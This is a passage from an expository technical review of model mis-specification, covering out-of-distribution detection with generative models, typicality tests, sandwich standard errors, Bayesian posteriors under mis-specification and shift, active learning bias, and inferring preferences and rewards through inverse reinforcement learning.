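Song and colleagues attributed the image results to mis-specification. Other researchers thought a correct density might behave the same way, because in high dimensions the points of highest density are not the ones a distribution usually produces.

The standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the mean, but almost every draw lies about √3,072, or 55, units away, where the log-density is lower by about 1,536 nats. Draws almost never land near the mean because that region has so little volume. They almost always fall in the typical set, which contains the points where −ln p(x) is close to its average value, the entropy. On this account, an image of a house number could have a high density under a correct model of CIFAR-10 and still lie outside the typical set. This would also explain why the models never generated anything resembling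 a house number.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. For a batch of M inputs, they computed the average of −ln p_θ(x) and its distance from the training-set average. They flagged the batch if this distance exceeded a threshold, which they set by drawing many batches of the same size from held-out data and taking the distance that 99% of them stayed below. When Glow, another normalizing flow, was trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches at M = 2 and all of them at M = 10, and wrongly flagged 1% of CIFAR-10 batches.

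In other cases the test failed badly. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of similar photographs in different classes, it flagged only about 20% of batches even at M = 150. With a PixelCNN trained on images of clothing, it flagged 1% of batches from NotMNIST, a set of images of letters, at M = 25. With a variational autoencoder, which generates images from a short hidden code, it flagged 99% on the same pair of datasets at M = 2, so the difference must come from the models. Nalisnick and colleagues were testing membership in the typical set of the fitted model, which can differ from the typical set of the true distribution.

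*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) defended the typical-set account with a test for single images. A model predicts each colour value from the ones before it. If the model is correct, its prediction errors on familiar images are uncorrelated, or white noise. The test adds up the squared correlations between errors at various distances and flags an image if the sum is large. It needs a good estimate of the average next value but not of the full density.

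Wang and colleagues fitted a plain multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10. Its density gave an AUC of 0.02 on SVHN, while the white-noise test based on the same Gaussian gave 0.95. They concluded that the failure of likelihood does not prove that a model is badly fitted, since even a simple Gaussian showed the same pattern. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a single Gaussian is surely mis-specified for photographs and would be expected to fail whether or not bad fit is the reason likelihood fails.

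The success of such a simple test also revealed a weakness in the benchmark. The two datasets must differ in low-level texture, because a model that captures only linear relations between pixels could separate them. When Wang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and the non-overlapping classes of CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, the linear test's AUC fell to 0.60, while the white-noise test reached 0.84 on the errors of a variational autoencoder.

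In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) attributed the failures to the models themselves. They called the cause "estimation error", by which they meant any gap between the fitted and the true distribution, including one due to a mis-specified family. Their main premise was that the true CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce an image of a house number, even in infinitely many draws. If that is so, the true density of such an image is zero, and a correct model would separate the two datasets perfectly.

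They also showed that a model can generate good images and have an excellent held-out loss but still fail at detection. Suppose the true distribution gives equal probability to a million images, and another 10,000 images are impossible. A model takes 1% of the total probability from the real images and divides it equally among the impossible ones. Each impossible image now has probability 10⁻⁶, slightly more than the 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ of each real one, but the average log-loss has risen only from 13.82 to 13.83 nats. If there are just 100 impossible images, moving 0.01% is enough, and the loss rises by 0.0001 nats. This second model would generate an impossible image about once in 10,000 attempts, so the absence of house numbers among a model's samples does not show that its density is right.

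Zhang and colleagues regarded the typical set as an arbitrary boundary. If a coin has a 75% chance of giving a 1, a long sequence of flips will almost always have close to 75% ones, and such sequences form the typical set. The all-ones sequence is more probable than any of them but lies outside the set. Replacing one of them with the all-ones sequence keeps the set the same size and raises its total probability, so high probability and small size cannot justify excluding it. In the researchers' view, typicality tests work when they happen to compensate for a model's errors, because images whose likelihood the model overestimates lie far from the average likelihood.

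One of their experiments bears on whether the model family is at fault. They trained PixelCNN++ on clothing with an extra term that lowered the likelihood of handwritten digits. The AUC on digits rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of held-out clothing dropped only from −1,550 to −1,562. The family therefore contained models that fitted the clothing nearly as well and ranked the digits correctly, but ordinary training did not produce them. A richer family may not have been necessary for this pair of datasets. However, the extra term requires examples of the unfamiliar data, and the experiment tested no other pair.

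The dispute is about whether the true distribution of the photographs has zero density at images of house numbers. Zhang and colleagues concede that nobody can test this. Le Lan and Dinh replied that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the photographs would make their density positive everywhere.

Because the true density of real images is unknown, Wang and colleagues used a variational autoencoder as the true distribution, drew 80,000 images from it, and trained two other models on them. As unfamiliar inputs, they took images from the same autoencoder with half of the hidden code set to zero, which typically had a higher true density than ordinary ones. PixelCNN++ reproduced that ordering fairly clearly. An energy-based model, which learns an unnormalised density, gave the two groups densities that overlapped much more than the true ones. Energy-based models had sometimes given lower likelihoods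 to unfamiliar photographs, but this result suggests that a low likelihood for an unfamiliar image may itself be an error. Far from the training data, the estimate depends heavily on the design of the model.

### What no single test can detect

Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on tests that score a single input, which applies even when the model is perfect and the score is designed with full knowledge of p. Unless the score almost always determines the input completely, there are other distributions q for which the test's power equals its false-alarm rate, so it detects them no better than guessing would.

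The proof uses a different distribution whose scores have the same distribution as those of the original. If p is the standard Gaussian in two dimensions, the score ln p(x) depends only on the distance from the origin. Moving every point drawn from p to the diagonal line through the origin, while keeping its distance from the origin, therefore leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. The new distribution lies entirely on this line, to which p assigns probability zero. A test that flags both high and low likelihoods also fails here, because it uses the same score.

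By the theorem, each test fails to detect some alternatives, but another test may detect those easily, so the theorem does not rule out detection in general. In the example, checking whether the two coordinates are equal would detect the alternative. The theorem also concerns decisions about one input at a time, and tests on whole samples can use more information.

An analyst can therefore prove that a detector works only after restricting which distributions the unfamiliar inputs might come from. If she can specify that distribution, q, the likelihood ratio is the best test. If she can assume that unfamiliar inputs lie entirely where p is zero, a correct density detects all of them, and she needs to learn only where p is positive. If p and q overlap, some errors are unavoidable, and a wrong density can detect unfamiliar inputs better than the right one. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated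 this by treating a trained Glow model as the true density and fitting a smaller, partly trained model to 40,000 of its samples. When the unfamiliar images were photographs of celebrities, the true density gave an AUC of 0.96 and the smaller model gave 0.98.

### The same distribution in other coordinates

A density also depends on the units and coordinates in which the analyst records the data. If f is a smooth, reversible function of a one-dimensional input x, the density of z = f(x) is

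p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|.

The density falls where f stretches the axis and rises where f compresses it. Le Lan and Dinh used this to argue that a perfect density cannot by itself define what counts as unusual. For example, the data can be recorded as u = F(x), where F is the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of a value no greater than x. The slope of F is p_X(x), so the density of u is p_X(x)/p_X(x) = 1 everywhere between 0 and 1.

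In the two-cluster example, the point x = 0 becomes u = 0.5, and the almost empty interval from −0.7 to 0.7 shrinks to a width of about 0.001. The density there is now 1, the same as in the middle of the clusters. The analyst can still recover x from u, so no information is lost. But neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can single out the gap any more, because every point has exactly the average log-density.

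Le Lan and Dinh extended the construction to many dimensions. They showed how to find coordinates in which the true density ranks the inputs in almost any chosen order. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

The typical-set puzzle also depends on the choice of coordinates. In ordinary coordinates, the density of the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian is highest at the mean. The density of the distance from the mean, however, is zero at the mean and highest at a distance of about 55, close to where the samples lie.

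The usual coordinates are also somewhat arbitrary, although nobody chooses ones like u = F(x) to defeat a detector. Pixel values, for example, depend on the camera's settings and on how software resized the image. This form of the argument applies only to continuous data. For discrete data, Le Lan and Dinh point to similar choices about which inputs to treat as the same, such as how to split text into units. Zhang and colleagues answered that an input outside the region where p is positive stays outside it in any coordinates. This defends their account against the argument as long as familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap.

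Changing coordinates doesn't change the probability of a region, so the analyst keeps her false-alarm rate if she maps the flagged region to the new coordinates. Ratios of densities don't change either, because p(x) and q(x) are both divided by the same slope. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the likelihood-ratio test, but the test requires a choice of q. One version uses an image compressor such as PNG as q, on the assumption that unfamiliar images with high likelihoods are simple. When Wang and colleagues combined this version with a model that predicts pixels one at a time, the AUC was 0.86 for SVHN against CIFAR-10. With TinyImageNet as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, it was 0.39.

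### Detectors built on classifiers

Many detectors use a classifier that the developer already has instead of a density model of raw images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines two common kinds. One measures how far an input's features, the values in a late layer of the network, lie from those of the training data. The other treats uncertainty about the label as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. The paper calls the whole approach "misspecified", meaning that it addresses the wrong question.

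A network can be trained to tell a few classes apart without learning what distinguishes them from everything else. Li and colleagues trained one on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The features of dogs overlapped with those of cats, and a detector based on distance in feature space had an AUC of 0.537.

They also tested four networks trained on ImageNet. For each network, they trained a linear classifier on its features, using images labelled as familiar or unfamiliar. A real detector would not have these labels. Even with them, the classifier could not clearly separate the two groups on the harder datasets. They regard the remaining error as irreducible for any method that uses those features, although a non-linear classifier might have removed some of it.

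When Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that best distinguished a particular unfamiliar dataset, the AUC of the distance-based method rose by more than 0.10 on average. But with one of the networks, the directions that suited one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others. A developer would need to know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect before choosing directions, just as the likelihood ratio requires a choice of q.

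Uncertainty about the label has a different defect, in that it does not measure whether an input is unfamiliar. A classifier can be unsure about a blurred photograph of a cat, which is an ordinary input, and yet confidently label an aeroplane that has a few cat-like features. Li and colleagues argue that estimates of epistemic uncertainty do not solve this problem either.

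## Error bars and Bayesian uncertainty

A model's stated uncertainty should show when a prediction is unreliable, even if no separate detector flags it. Classical statistics expresses this uncertainty through standard errors and confidence intervals, and Bayesian statistics through a probability distribution over the models in the family. Both are usually calculated on the assumption that the family contains the true distribution.

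### Two forms of Fisher information

The Fisher information has two definitions, which agree if the family is well-specified. For a family with one parameter, let s_θ(x) be the slope of ln f_θ(x) with respect to θ, which statisticians call the score. At the best-fitting parameter θ\*, define

A = −E_p[ds_θ/dθ] and B = E_p[s_θ²].

A is the curvature of the average log-loss at its minimum, and B measures how much the slope varies from one observation to the next.

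Every density integrates to 1, so ∫ f_θ dx = 1 for all θ. Differentiating once gives ∫ s_θ f_θ dx = 0, and differentiating again gives

∫ (ds_θ/dθ) f_θ dx + ∫ s_θ² f_θ dx = 0.

If the data come from f_θ itself, the average of s_θ² therefore equals minus the average of ds_θ/dθ. In a well-specified family, p is f_θ\*, so A = B. In a mis-specified family, A and B generally differ, because they are averages over p, whereas the identity holds for averages over f_θ\*.

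The difference affects the standard error. The maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ is the value at which the average score of the sample is zero. Near θ\*, a straight-line approximation gives 0 ≈ s̄ − A(θ̂ − θ\*), where s̄ is the average score at θ\*. The error of the estimate is then about s̄/A. Since s̄ averages n independent scores with mean zero and variance B, the error has variance B/(A²n). With several parameters, A and B are matrices and the covariance of the estimate is

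A⁻¹BA⁻¹/n.

Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance and usually credit it to Huber (1967) and White (1982). If A = B, it reduces to the textbook formula A⁻¹/n. An analyst can estimate both matrices from the sample without knowing p, and the information matrix test for mis-specification uses the difference between them.

Suppose an analyst estimates the mean of 900 Gaussian observations, assuming a variance of 1 when the true variance is 9. The score is x − μ, so A = 1 and B = 9. The textbook standard error is √(1/900), or 0.033, while the sandwich formula gives the true value, √(9/900), or 0.1. The nominal 95% interval extends 0.065, or 0.65 true standard errors, on either side of the estimate, so it contains the true mean only about 49% of the time. More data will not improve the coverage, because both standard errors shrink at the same rate.

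Mis-specification can also make the reported error too large. In the earlier example, the analyst wrongly assumes a mean of zero when the true mean and variance are both 1, and the estimated variance converges to 2. With 600 observations, the textbook standard error is 0.115 and the sandwich one is 0.1. The sandwich interval, roughly 2 ± 0.2, has the right coverage for the pseudo-true value, but the true variance is ten standard errors from the interval's center. The sandwich formula corrects the standard error but doesn't change the value the estimate converges to. Shalizi, in *Misspecification in Statistical Models*, calls the sandwich matrix "our friend" but thinks statisticians need to go beyond it, and he lists the interpretation of parameters in mis-specified models among the topics he wants to understand better.

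### What the posterior concentrates on

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, which is a distribution over the members of the model family, and multiplies it by the likelihood of the data to obtain the posterior. To predict, she averages the members' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty appears as differences among the predictions of members that still have appreciable weight.

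For any two members, the log of their posterior odds is

ln(prior odds) + Σ ln[f_θ₁(x_i)/f_θ₂(x_i)] ≈ ln(prior odds) + n[D(p ‖ f_θ₂) − D(p ‖ f_θ₁)].

The posterior odds in favour of the member with the smaller KL divergence grow exponentially with n. For example, a family might contain only two coins, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.7 of producing a 1, when the true coin is fair. If the analyst starts with even odds and sees 50 ones in 100 flips, the posterior odds are about 800 to 1 in favour of the 0.4 coin. After 500 ones in 1,000 flips, they are about 10²⁹ to 1. Bayes' rule only compares members with each other, so the leading coin's poor fit does not slow this growth.

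In the example with the wrong variance, a flat prior gives the mean a posterior standard deviation of 0.033. The Bayesian 95% interval is the same as the textbook one, so it also covers the true mean 49% of the time.

Predictions far from the data can be much worse. The line fitted to y = x² on [0, 1] predicts 1.83 at x = 2, where the true value is 4. A linear model with Gaussian noise treats the curvature as noise and estimates the noise's standard deviation as 0.075, so the error of 2.17 is about 29 standard deviations. Uncertainty about the line adds little. The standard deviation of the line's value at x = 2 is about 0.039 with 100 examples and 0.004 with 10,000, while the error stays at 2.17. Conformal prediction, which sets the width of its intervals from held-out errors, would not help if those errors also came from [0, 1].

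The error bars don't reveal this failure. The posterior measures uncertainty about which line is best, and more data reduce that uncertainty, but it assigns no probability to the relation not being a line.

### A posterior that favours the wrong members

A posterior does not always concentrate on the best-fitting member of the model at a reasonable sample size. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed this with ordinary linear regression in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. They generated each data point by tossing a fair coin. On heads, all the inputs and the output were zero. On tails, the inputs were independent standard Gaussians, and the output was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs plus noise with variance 1/20. The candidate models used between 0 and 50 of the inputs and assumed the same noise variance for every data point.

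The family contains the true regression function and is wrong only about the noise, which is absent from half of the points. Its best-fitting member has the correct coefficients and a variance of 1/40, the average of the two noise levels. This member predicts best by squared error, and its variance equals its average squared error.

Standard Bayesian inference nevertheless favoured models with far too many inputs. It predicted badly and underestimated its errors. It recovered at very large sample sizes, but needed much more data to do so with 100 candidate inputs than with 50. On data with constant noise, it worked very well and the extra inputs did no harm.

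In a version with polynomials, the true function was zero everywhere and about 50 of the 100 points lay exactly on it. Standard Bayes overfitted but did well when the researchers removed those points.

Accurate points can do harm because Bayesian prediction averages over models. When all the inputs are zero, every linear function without an intercept predicts zero, but elsewhere the functions disagree. An average of many complex models therefore gives narrow predictions at those points and wide ones elsewhere, which follows the pattern of the true noise. No single model in the average can do this, so the average can have a lower log-loss than the best-fitting model. The posterior gives weight to the complex models because together they predict well by log-loss, although their squared error is poor. Grünwald and van Ommen therefore consider standard Bayes adequate for an analyst who cares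 only about log-loss.

Their repair raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × likelihood(θ)^η.

Setting η = 1 gives the standard posterior, and η = 0 leaves the prior unchanged. Values in between reduce the influence of the data. This is one kind of generalised posterior, and others replace the log-loss with a different loss function.

Choosing η is difficult. Minimising the log-loss of the averaged predictions tends to give an η close to 1, because the average already does well by that measure. The SafeBayes algorithm instead goes through the data in order for each candidate η. At each new point, it computes the generalised posterior from the earlier points and records the expected log-loss, on the new point, of a single member drawn at random from that posterior. It then selects the η with the smallest total. A posterior spread over members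 that disagree scores badly on this measure, even if their average predicts well.

In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4. In the main experiments, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes when the model was correct and far better when the model was wrong. It needed about twice as much data with the wrong model as with the correct one, as expected when half of the points carry little information.

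The evidence for inconsistency here is experimental. Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved that Bayesian inference can fail permanently, but for a more artificial classification problem. Grünwald and van Ommen call their own setup "evilly chosen" and say further study is needed to determine whether similar failures occur in real data. The convergence theorem for SafeBayes also assumes a limit on how much the members' densities can differ, and it applies to an average of the posteriors from all sample sizes so far.

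### Averages that beat the best member

Masegosa (2019) argues in *Learning under Model Misspecification* that Bayesian predictions are suboptimal in a mis-specified family mainly because the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting member. The two coins illustrate this. When the true coin is fair, the posterior concentrates on the 0.4 coin, which has an expected loss of 0.714 nats per flip. Averaging the two coins' predictions, with a weight of 2/3 on the 0.4 coin and 1/3 on the 0.7 coin, gives a prediction of exactly 0.5 and lowers the loss to 0.693. If the analyst instead draws one coin at random with the same weights and predicts with it, her expected loss is 0.736.

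For any set of weights, the loss of the averaged prediction is at most the average loss of the members:

−ln(average of f_θ(x)) ≤ average of −ln f_θ(x).

Masegosa built on a 2016 result by Germain and colleagues, which showed that the Bayesian posterior minimises a bound on the right-hand side. In the limit of large samples, putting all the weight on the best single member minimises that side. This also minimises the left-hand side only if no average of members predicts better than that member. A well-specified family satisfies this condition, and so does a convex one, because it already contains every average.

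His remedy subtracts a diversity term, which measures how much the members' predicted probabilities differ on the data. The learner then minimises

average training loss − diversity + KL(weights ‖ prior)/n.

In the earlier example, the model assumes a variance of 1 when the true variance is 9. Giving the mean a distribution with variance 8 would make the variance of the predictions exactly right. But that distribution would no longer measure uncertainty about the mean, which has a standard error of only 0.1 after 900 observations, so it would be unsuitable for inference about the mean.

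Grünwald and van Ommen want the posterior to concentrate, while Masegosa wants to prevent it, because their aims differ. The best single member of the model is a good target in Grünwald and van Ommen's problem if the aim is low squared error and a trustworthy estimate of the noise, but it may not be if the aim is low log-loss for an averaged prediction.

Masegosa tested his method on small networks with 20 hidden units, using clothing images from Fashion-MNIST and photographs from CIFAR-10. All members of his ensembles started from the same weights and saw the same batches of data, so they would have stayed identical without the diversity term. These ensembles outperformed a single network. The versions that learned a distribution over weights also beat a standard approximate Bayesian method, except in classifying CIFAR-10, where none of them beat a single network. These comparisons support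 the diversity term, but none used the exact posterior. Masegosa hypothesized that in ordinary deep ensembles, which train several networks from different random starting points, the random starts supply the diversity.

### The dispute over cold posteriors

A Bayesian neural network has a prior over its weights, usually an independent Gaussian for each. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so most methods approximate it. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled it carefully and found that it predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. They got better results from a "cold" posterior,

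posterior_T(w) ∝ [likelihood(w) × prior(w)]^(1/T),

with a temperature T well below 1. At T = 0.1 this counts every training example ten times and sharpens the prior to match.

SafeBayes gives the data less weight by using an η below 1, whereas a cold posterior gives them more weight by using a T below 1. Mis-specification alone therefore doesn't justify either adjustment, because the right direction depends on what is wrong with the model. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) nevertheless defends cold posteriors as a way to express the belief that the model is mis-specified.

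Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) argued in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* that common priors greatly overstate the noise in the labels of benchmarks such as CIFAR-10. If people labelled the images carefully, relabelling them would yield little new information, and a cold posterior can reflect this better than the standard one.

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) reached a different conclusion with an experiment that used much more computation. It used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which samples from the posterior by simulating a particle moving over its surface. The experiment ran on 512 specialised processors, and the CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. At T = 1, the sampled networks had better accuracy and log-loss than either an ordinary network or an ensemble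 of 50. For a model that classified film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-loss of all the temperatures tested.

A later study traced the advantage of cold posteriors largely to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. The advantage disappeared when the researchers switched augmentation off in the first study's code. Augmentation is hard to represent in the likelihood, because the formula miscounts the information in the altered copies. On this account, the original result reflected a problem with the likelihood under augmentation more than a problem with Bayesian inference using a sound likelihood.

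The experiment does not show that the networks are well-specified, because a mis-specified family can also predict well on data from the source distribution. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) cites later papers that link the effect to underfitting or examine whether a more confident prior could replace it.

### Bayesian networks under shift

In the same experiment, however, the HMC networks were less robust than deep ensembles on corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test images, and less robust than a single ordinary network when the corruption was severe. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) examined the cause in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. The Bayesian average classified 44% of heavily pixelated images correctly, compared with 69% for the ordinary network, even though it was more than five percentage points better on clean images.

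For example, some pixels near the edges of the handwritten digit images in the MNIST dataset are black, with value zero, in every training image. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so it doesn't affect the likelihood and its posterior is the same as its prior. Each sampled network therefore has a random value for this weight. When noise brightens the pixel in a test image, the weight passes the noise on to the next layer. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights instead sets the weight to zero, so the network ignores the pixel.

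Black pixels are one case of a more general problem, which occurs whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training data. In experiments on MNIST, sampled weights closely matched the prior in directions where the images hardly vary, and adding noise in those directions hurt the predictions of the Bayesian average but not those of the ordinary network. Because networks are non-linear in their weights, averaging over samples does not cancel the effect. Bayesian linear regression does not have this problem because its average prediction equals that of the single most probable set of weights.

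The straight line failed because its posterior concentrated on a wrong member of the family, whereas here the posterior doesn't concentrate at all in some directions. The family contains a reasonable solution, since ordinary training finds one, although this doesn't prove that it contains the true distribution. The problem is under-specification, as in the ceiling-height example. The data don't constrain the posterior in those directions, so the prior determines it. If the prior treats an always-black pixel as just as relevant as any other, the predictions are poor when that pixel changes.

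One proposed remedy is a prior that makes first-layer weights small in directions where the training inputs vary little. It improved accuracy under most kinds of shift, but on images with altered contrast the Bayesian average was still worse than an ordinary network. Cold posteriors at T = 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise, but they made results worse on other corruptions and improved them little on average. Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member is trained in the ordinary way, so their robustness here is not evidence that they approximate the posterior well.

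Studies from 2025 found both too little uncertainty and too much. *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Sheinkman and Wade, 2025) fitted small networks to noisy values of sin(10x)·x² and tested them outside the training range. Networks sampled by HMC often had the most accurate predictions, but the wide ones were so overconfident that their intervals contained almost none of the true values. A cruder approximation, which treats all the weights as independent, gave better intervals. Poor sampling may explain part of the overconfidence, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of mis-specification. The paper also notes that weighting whole models by their posterior probabilities is optimal only if the true model is among the candidates. As an alternative, it considers stacking, which chooses the model weights that give the best combined prediction on held-out data.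 Stacking can therefore keep several wrong models in use where the posterior would settle on one.

*Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (Fisher and Marzouk, 2025) studies networks with more parameters than data. Fisher and Marzouk restricted the inner weights to a finite list of candidates, which let them calculate the predictive distribution exactly. They constructed candidates that fitted the training data equally well but gave different predictions for new inputs. When the network, the input dimension and the training set grew in proportion, the predictive uncertainty did not shrink. A larger model family can thus replace confident error with uncertainty that remains as the training set grows. The result depends on a prior that gives weight to these candidates, and Fisher and Marzouk leave the effect of other priors to future work.

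Another limitation of the standard calculation is that the posterior over the weights does not depend on where the test input lies. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) argued that an input far from the training data is a reason for doubt, because the learned relation may not hold there, so they made the prior depend on the test input. For a yes-or-no outcome, their prior multiplies the plausibility of each set of weights by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes" that those weights give at the test input. This factor is about 25 times smaller for weights that give 0.99 than for weights that give 0.5. The prior also includes similar factors for the training inputs, and the training labels can outweigh it where they are informative.

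Slavutsky and Blei fit the method without data from the target by drawing small random samples from the training set. The samples' input distributions differ by chance, so they can serve as artificial shifts. Slavutsky and Blei report better accuracy and calibration than existing methods. The artificial shifts can only recombine inputs from the training set, so they are a weaker guide to regions of the input space that the set doesn't cover.

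### Learners that choose their own data

When a learner uses uncertainty estimates to decide which data to collect, poor estimates affect the evidence as well as what the user believes.

Bayesian experimental design chooses the next input, or design, by its expected information gain. This is the KL divergence from the new posterior to the old one, averaged over the outcomes the model predicts. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) points out that the analyst relies on the model twice, once to choose the experiment and once to interpret the result.

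In the earlier active-learning example, labelling only the two ends of the range gave a poor line for y = x². A learner that requests labels where it is most uncertain chooses the same points, because in a linear model with constant noise, uncertainty about the line is greatest at the ends. On [0, 2], with a little noise in the labels, it keeps requesting labels at 0 and 2, never collects the labels in the middle that would reveal the curve, and converges to y = 2x. At x = 1 it predicts 2 instead of 1, while its computed epistemic uncertainty falls towards zero.

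A 2022 paper by Sloman, Oppenheimer, Broomell and Shalizi calls this problem active learning bias. Barlas and colleagues cite it among the evidence that a mis-specified model can lead to uninformative or misleading designs. Their own example is a search for two hidden objects that emit signals, in which the learner chooses where on a plane to measure signal strength. With a correct model, it concentrates its measurements around the objects and locates them. If some readings are corrupted, the standard method misjudges which areas still need exploring, wastes measurements and fails to find both objects.

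Their remedy replaces the likelihood with a loss that gives less weight to surprising readings, and uses the same loss to choose the next measurement. One version multiplies the weight of a reading y by

(1 + (y − m)²/c²)^(−1/2),

where m and c can be the mean and standard deviation that the current model predicts. A reading three standard deviations from the prediction gets about a third of the full weight. In the search example, the learner explored more widely and found both objects. Barlas and colleagues report that the method tends to do better than the standard one when the model is wrong and can match it when the model is right. The strength of the update still requires a learning rate, which is hard to choose before there are any data.

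They tested outliers and wrong assumptions about noise, where the model still describes the underlying signal correctly. A wrong regression function is a harder case. If the learner that had settled on y = 2x did measure at x = 1, the correct reading would look like an outlier, and this weighting would discount the one observation that contradicts the line.

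## Inferring hidden quantities such as preferences

A latent variable is a quantity in a model that nobody observes, such as a buyer's utility or the preferences behind a driver's actions. An analyst can't check its inferred value against an outcome, as she eventually can with a prediction. Steinhardt argued that if the model family is mis-specified, the inferred value can be wrong even when the model predicts the observed data well.

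Economists, for example, often model a purchase y as depending on a utility z, which depends on recorded facts x such as the price. They choose the parameters that best predict y from x, then use the fitted model to infer z. If the model family is well-specified, this recovers the right distribution of z as data accumulate, provided that different parameter values give different distributions of y given x. In a mis-specified family, the inferred z is only whatever helps the model predict y. It need not be the buyer's utility, and the buyer's preferences may not fit any utility function.

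### A drinks model without temperature

Steinhardt's example is a dataset of drink purchases that leaves out the temperature, although buyers prefer cold drinks on hot days. Suppose hot and cold days are equally common, and buyers choose a cold drink over a hot one 90% of the time on hot days and 30% of the time on cold days. A logit model gives the probability of choosing the cold drink as 1/(1 + e^(−u)), where u is the gap in utility between the two drinks. An analyst who does not know the temperature sees buyers choose the cold drink 60% of the time and infers a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

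| Day | True choice rate | True utility gap | Inferred choice rate | Inferred utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 90% | 2.20 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Cold | 30% | −0.85 | 60% | 0.41 |

The inferred gap matches neither the true gap on any day nor the average of the true gaps, which is 0.67. In a heatwave, the model still predicts 60% when the correct figure is 90%.

Held-out purchases from the same mix of days would not reveal the error. If each purchase falls on a different, randomly chosen day, the purchases are independent draws with a 60% chance of a cold drink, and no model without temperature data could predict them better. The model family is well-specified for the recorded choices and wrong only about the utilities behind them.

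Recording more about the buyers can make the problem worse, because the model may attribute the effect of the heat to something that merely accompanies it. Suppose 80% of buyers wear sunglasses on hot days and 20% on cold days, and the sunglasses don't affect what they drink. Buyers with sunglasses then choose the cold drink 78% of the time, and buyers without them 42%. The model infers that sunglasses raise the utility gap by 1.59, so it predicts that a shop could sell more cold drinks by giving sunglasses away.

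A missing variable can also make utilities look closer together than they are. If a discount raises the true utility gap by 1 on every day, and the share choosing the cold drink rises from 60% to 75%, the estimate of that increase from a model without temperature is only 0.69. Steinhardt thought such errors mattered more in designing timber auctions, where a seller needs the bidders' utilities to predict how they would bid under different rules.

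### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) applies the same kind of inference to sequences of actions. It takes a record of what an agent did in each state and infers a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. Stuart Russell and others have proposed it as a way for AI systems to learn human values.

The inference needs a behavioural model of how an agent with a given reward would act. One common model assumes that the agent always acts optimally. Another, Boltzmann rationality, gives each action a probability proportional to e^(kQ), where Q is the expected total future reward after the action and k sets how reliably the agent picks better actions. The drinks model is the one-step case with k = 1. Maximum causal entropy, a third common model, assumes that the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly.

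In a follow-up essay, Steinhardt and Evans described several ways such a model can be wrong. It may include actions that the person could not take, and so treat her failure to take them as a preference. It may also assume that she knows more than she does. For example, if she walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes she knew it was closed infers that she wanted a walk and not a drink.

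In Steinhardt and Evans's experiment on procrastination, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. A perfectly rational agent would do it on the first day or never, since waiting gains nothing. Steinhardt and Evans gave the work a utility of −1 and inferred the reward that Alice attached to finishing. After six days of waiting, a model that allowed only optimal choice plus random noise assigned a very high probability to a reward below 1. When she did the work, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the model attributed her whole sequence of choices to noise. A second model, which also allowed hyperbolic discounting (a tendency to give too much weight to immediate effort), never assigned a high probability to the hypothesis that Alice didn't care about finishing.

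Long-term plans create a further difficulty because evidence about the goal can be a small part of the data. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something on day 100. The theory that she enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes her goal but gets two days wrong is 98% accurate, so a learner that selects for accuracy will choose the wrong theory. That theory predicts that she would continue the task even if a shortcut to the goal appeared. Much of the available data also consists of short snapshots of many people's behavior, which seldom include the day someone reaches a long-term goal.

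### Which errors the inference can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, compared the three standard behavioural models. They worked out when a learner with unlimited data would still infer a reward equivalent to the true one despite assuming the wrong model of the person's behaviour. The optimality model was highly sensitive to such errors, the Boltzmann model tolerated at least moderate ones, and the maximum causal entropy model fell in between.

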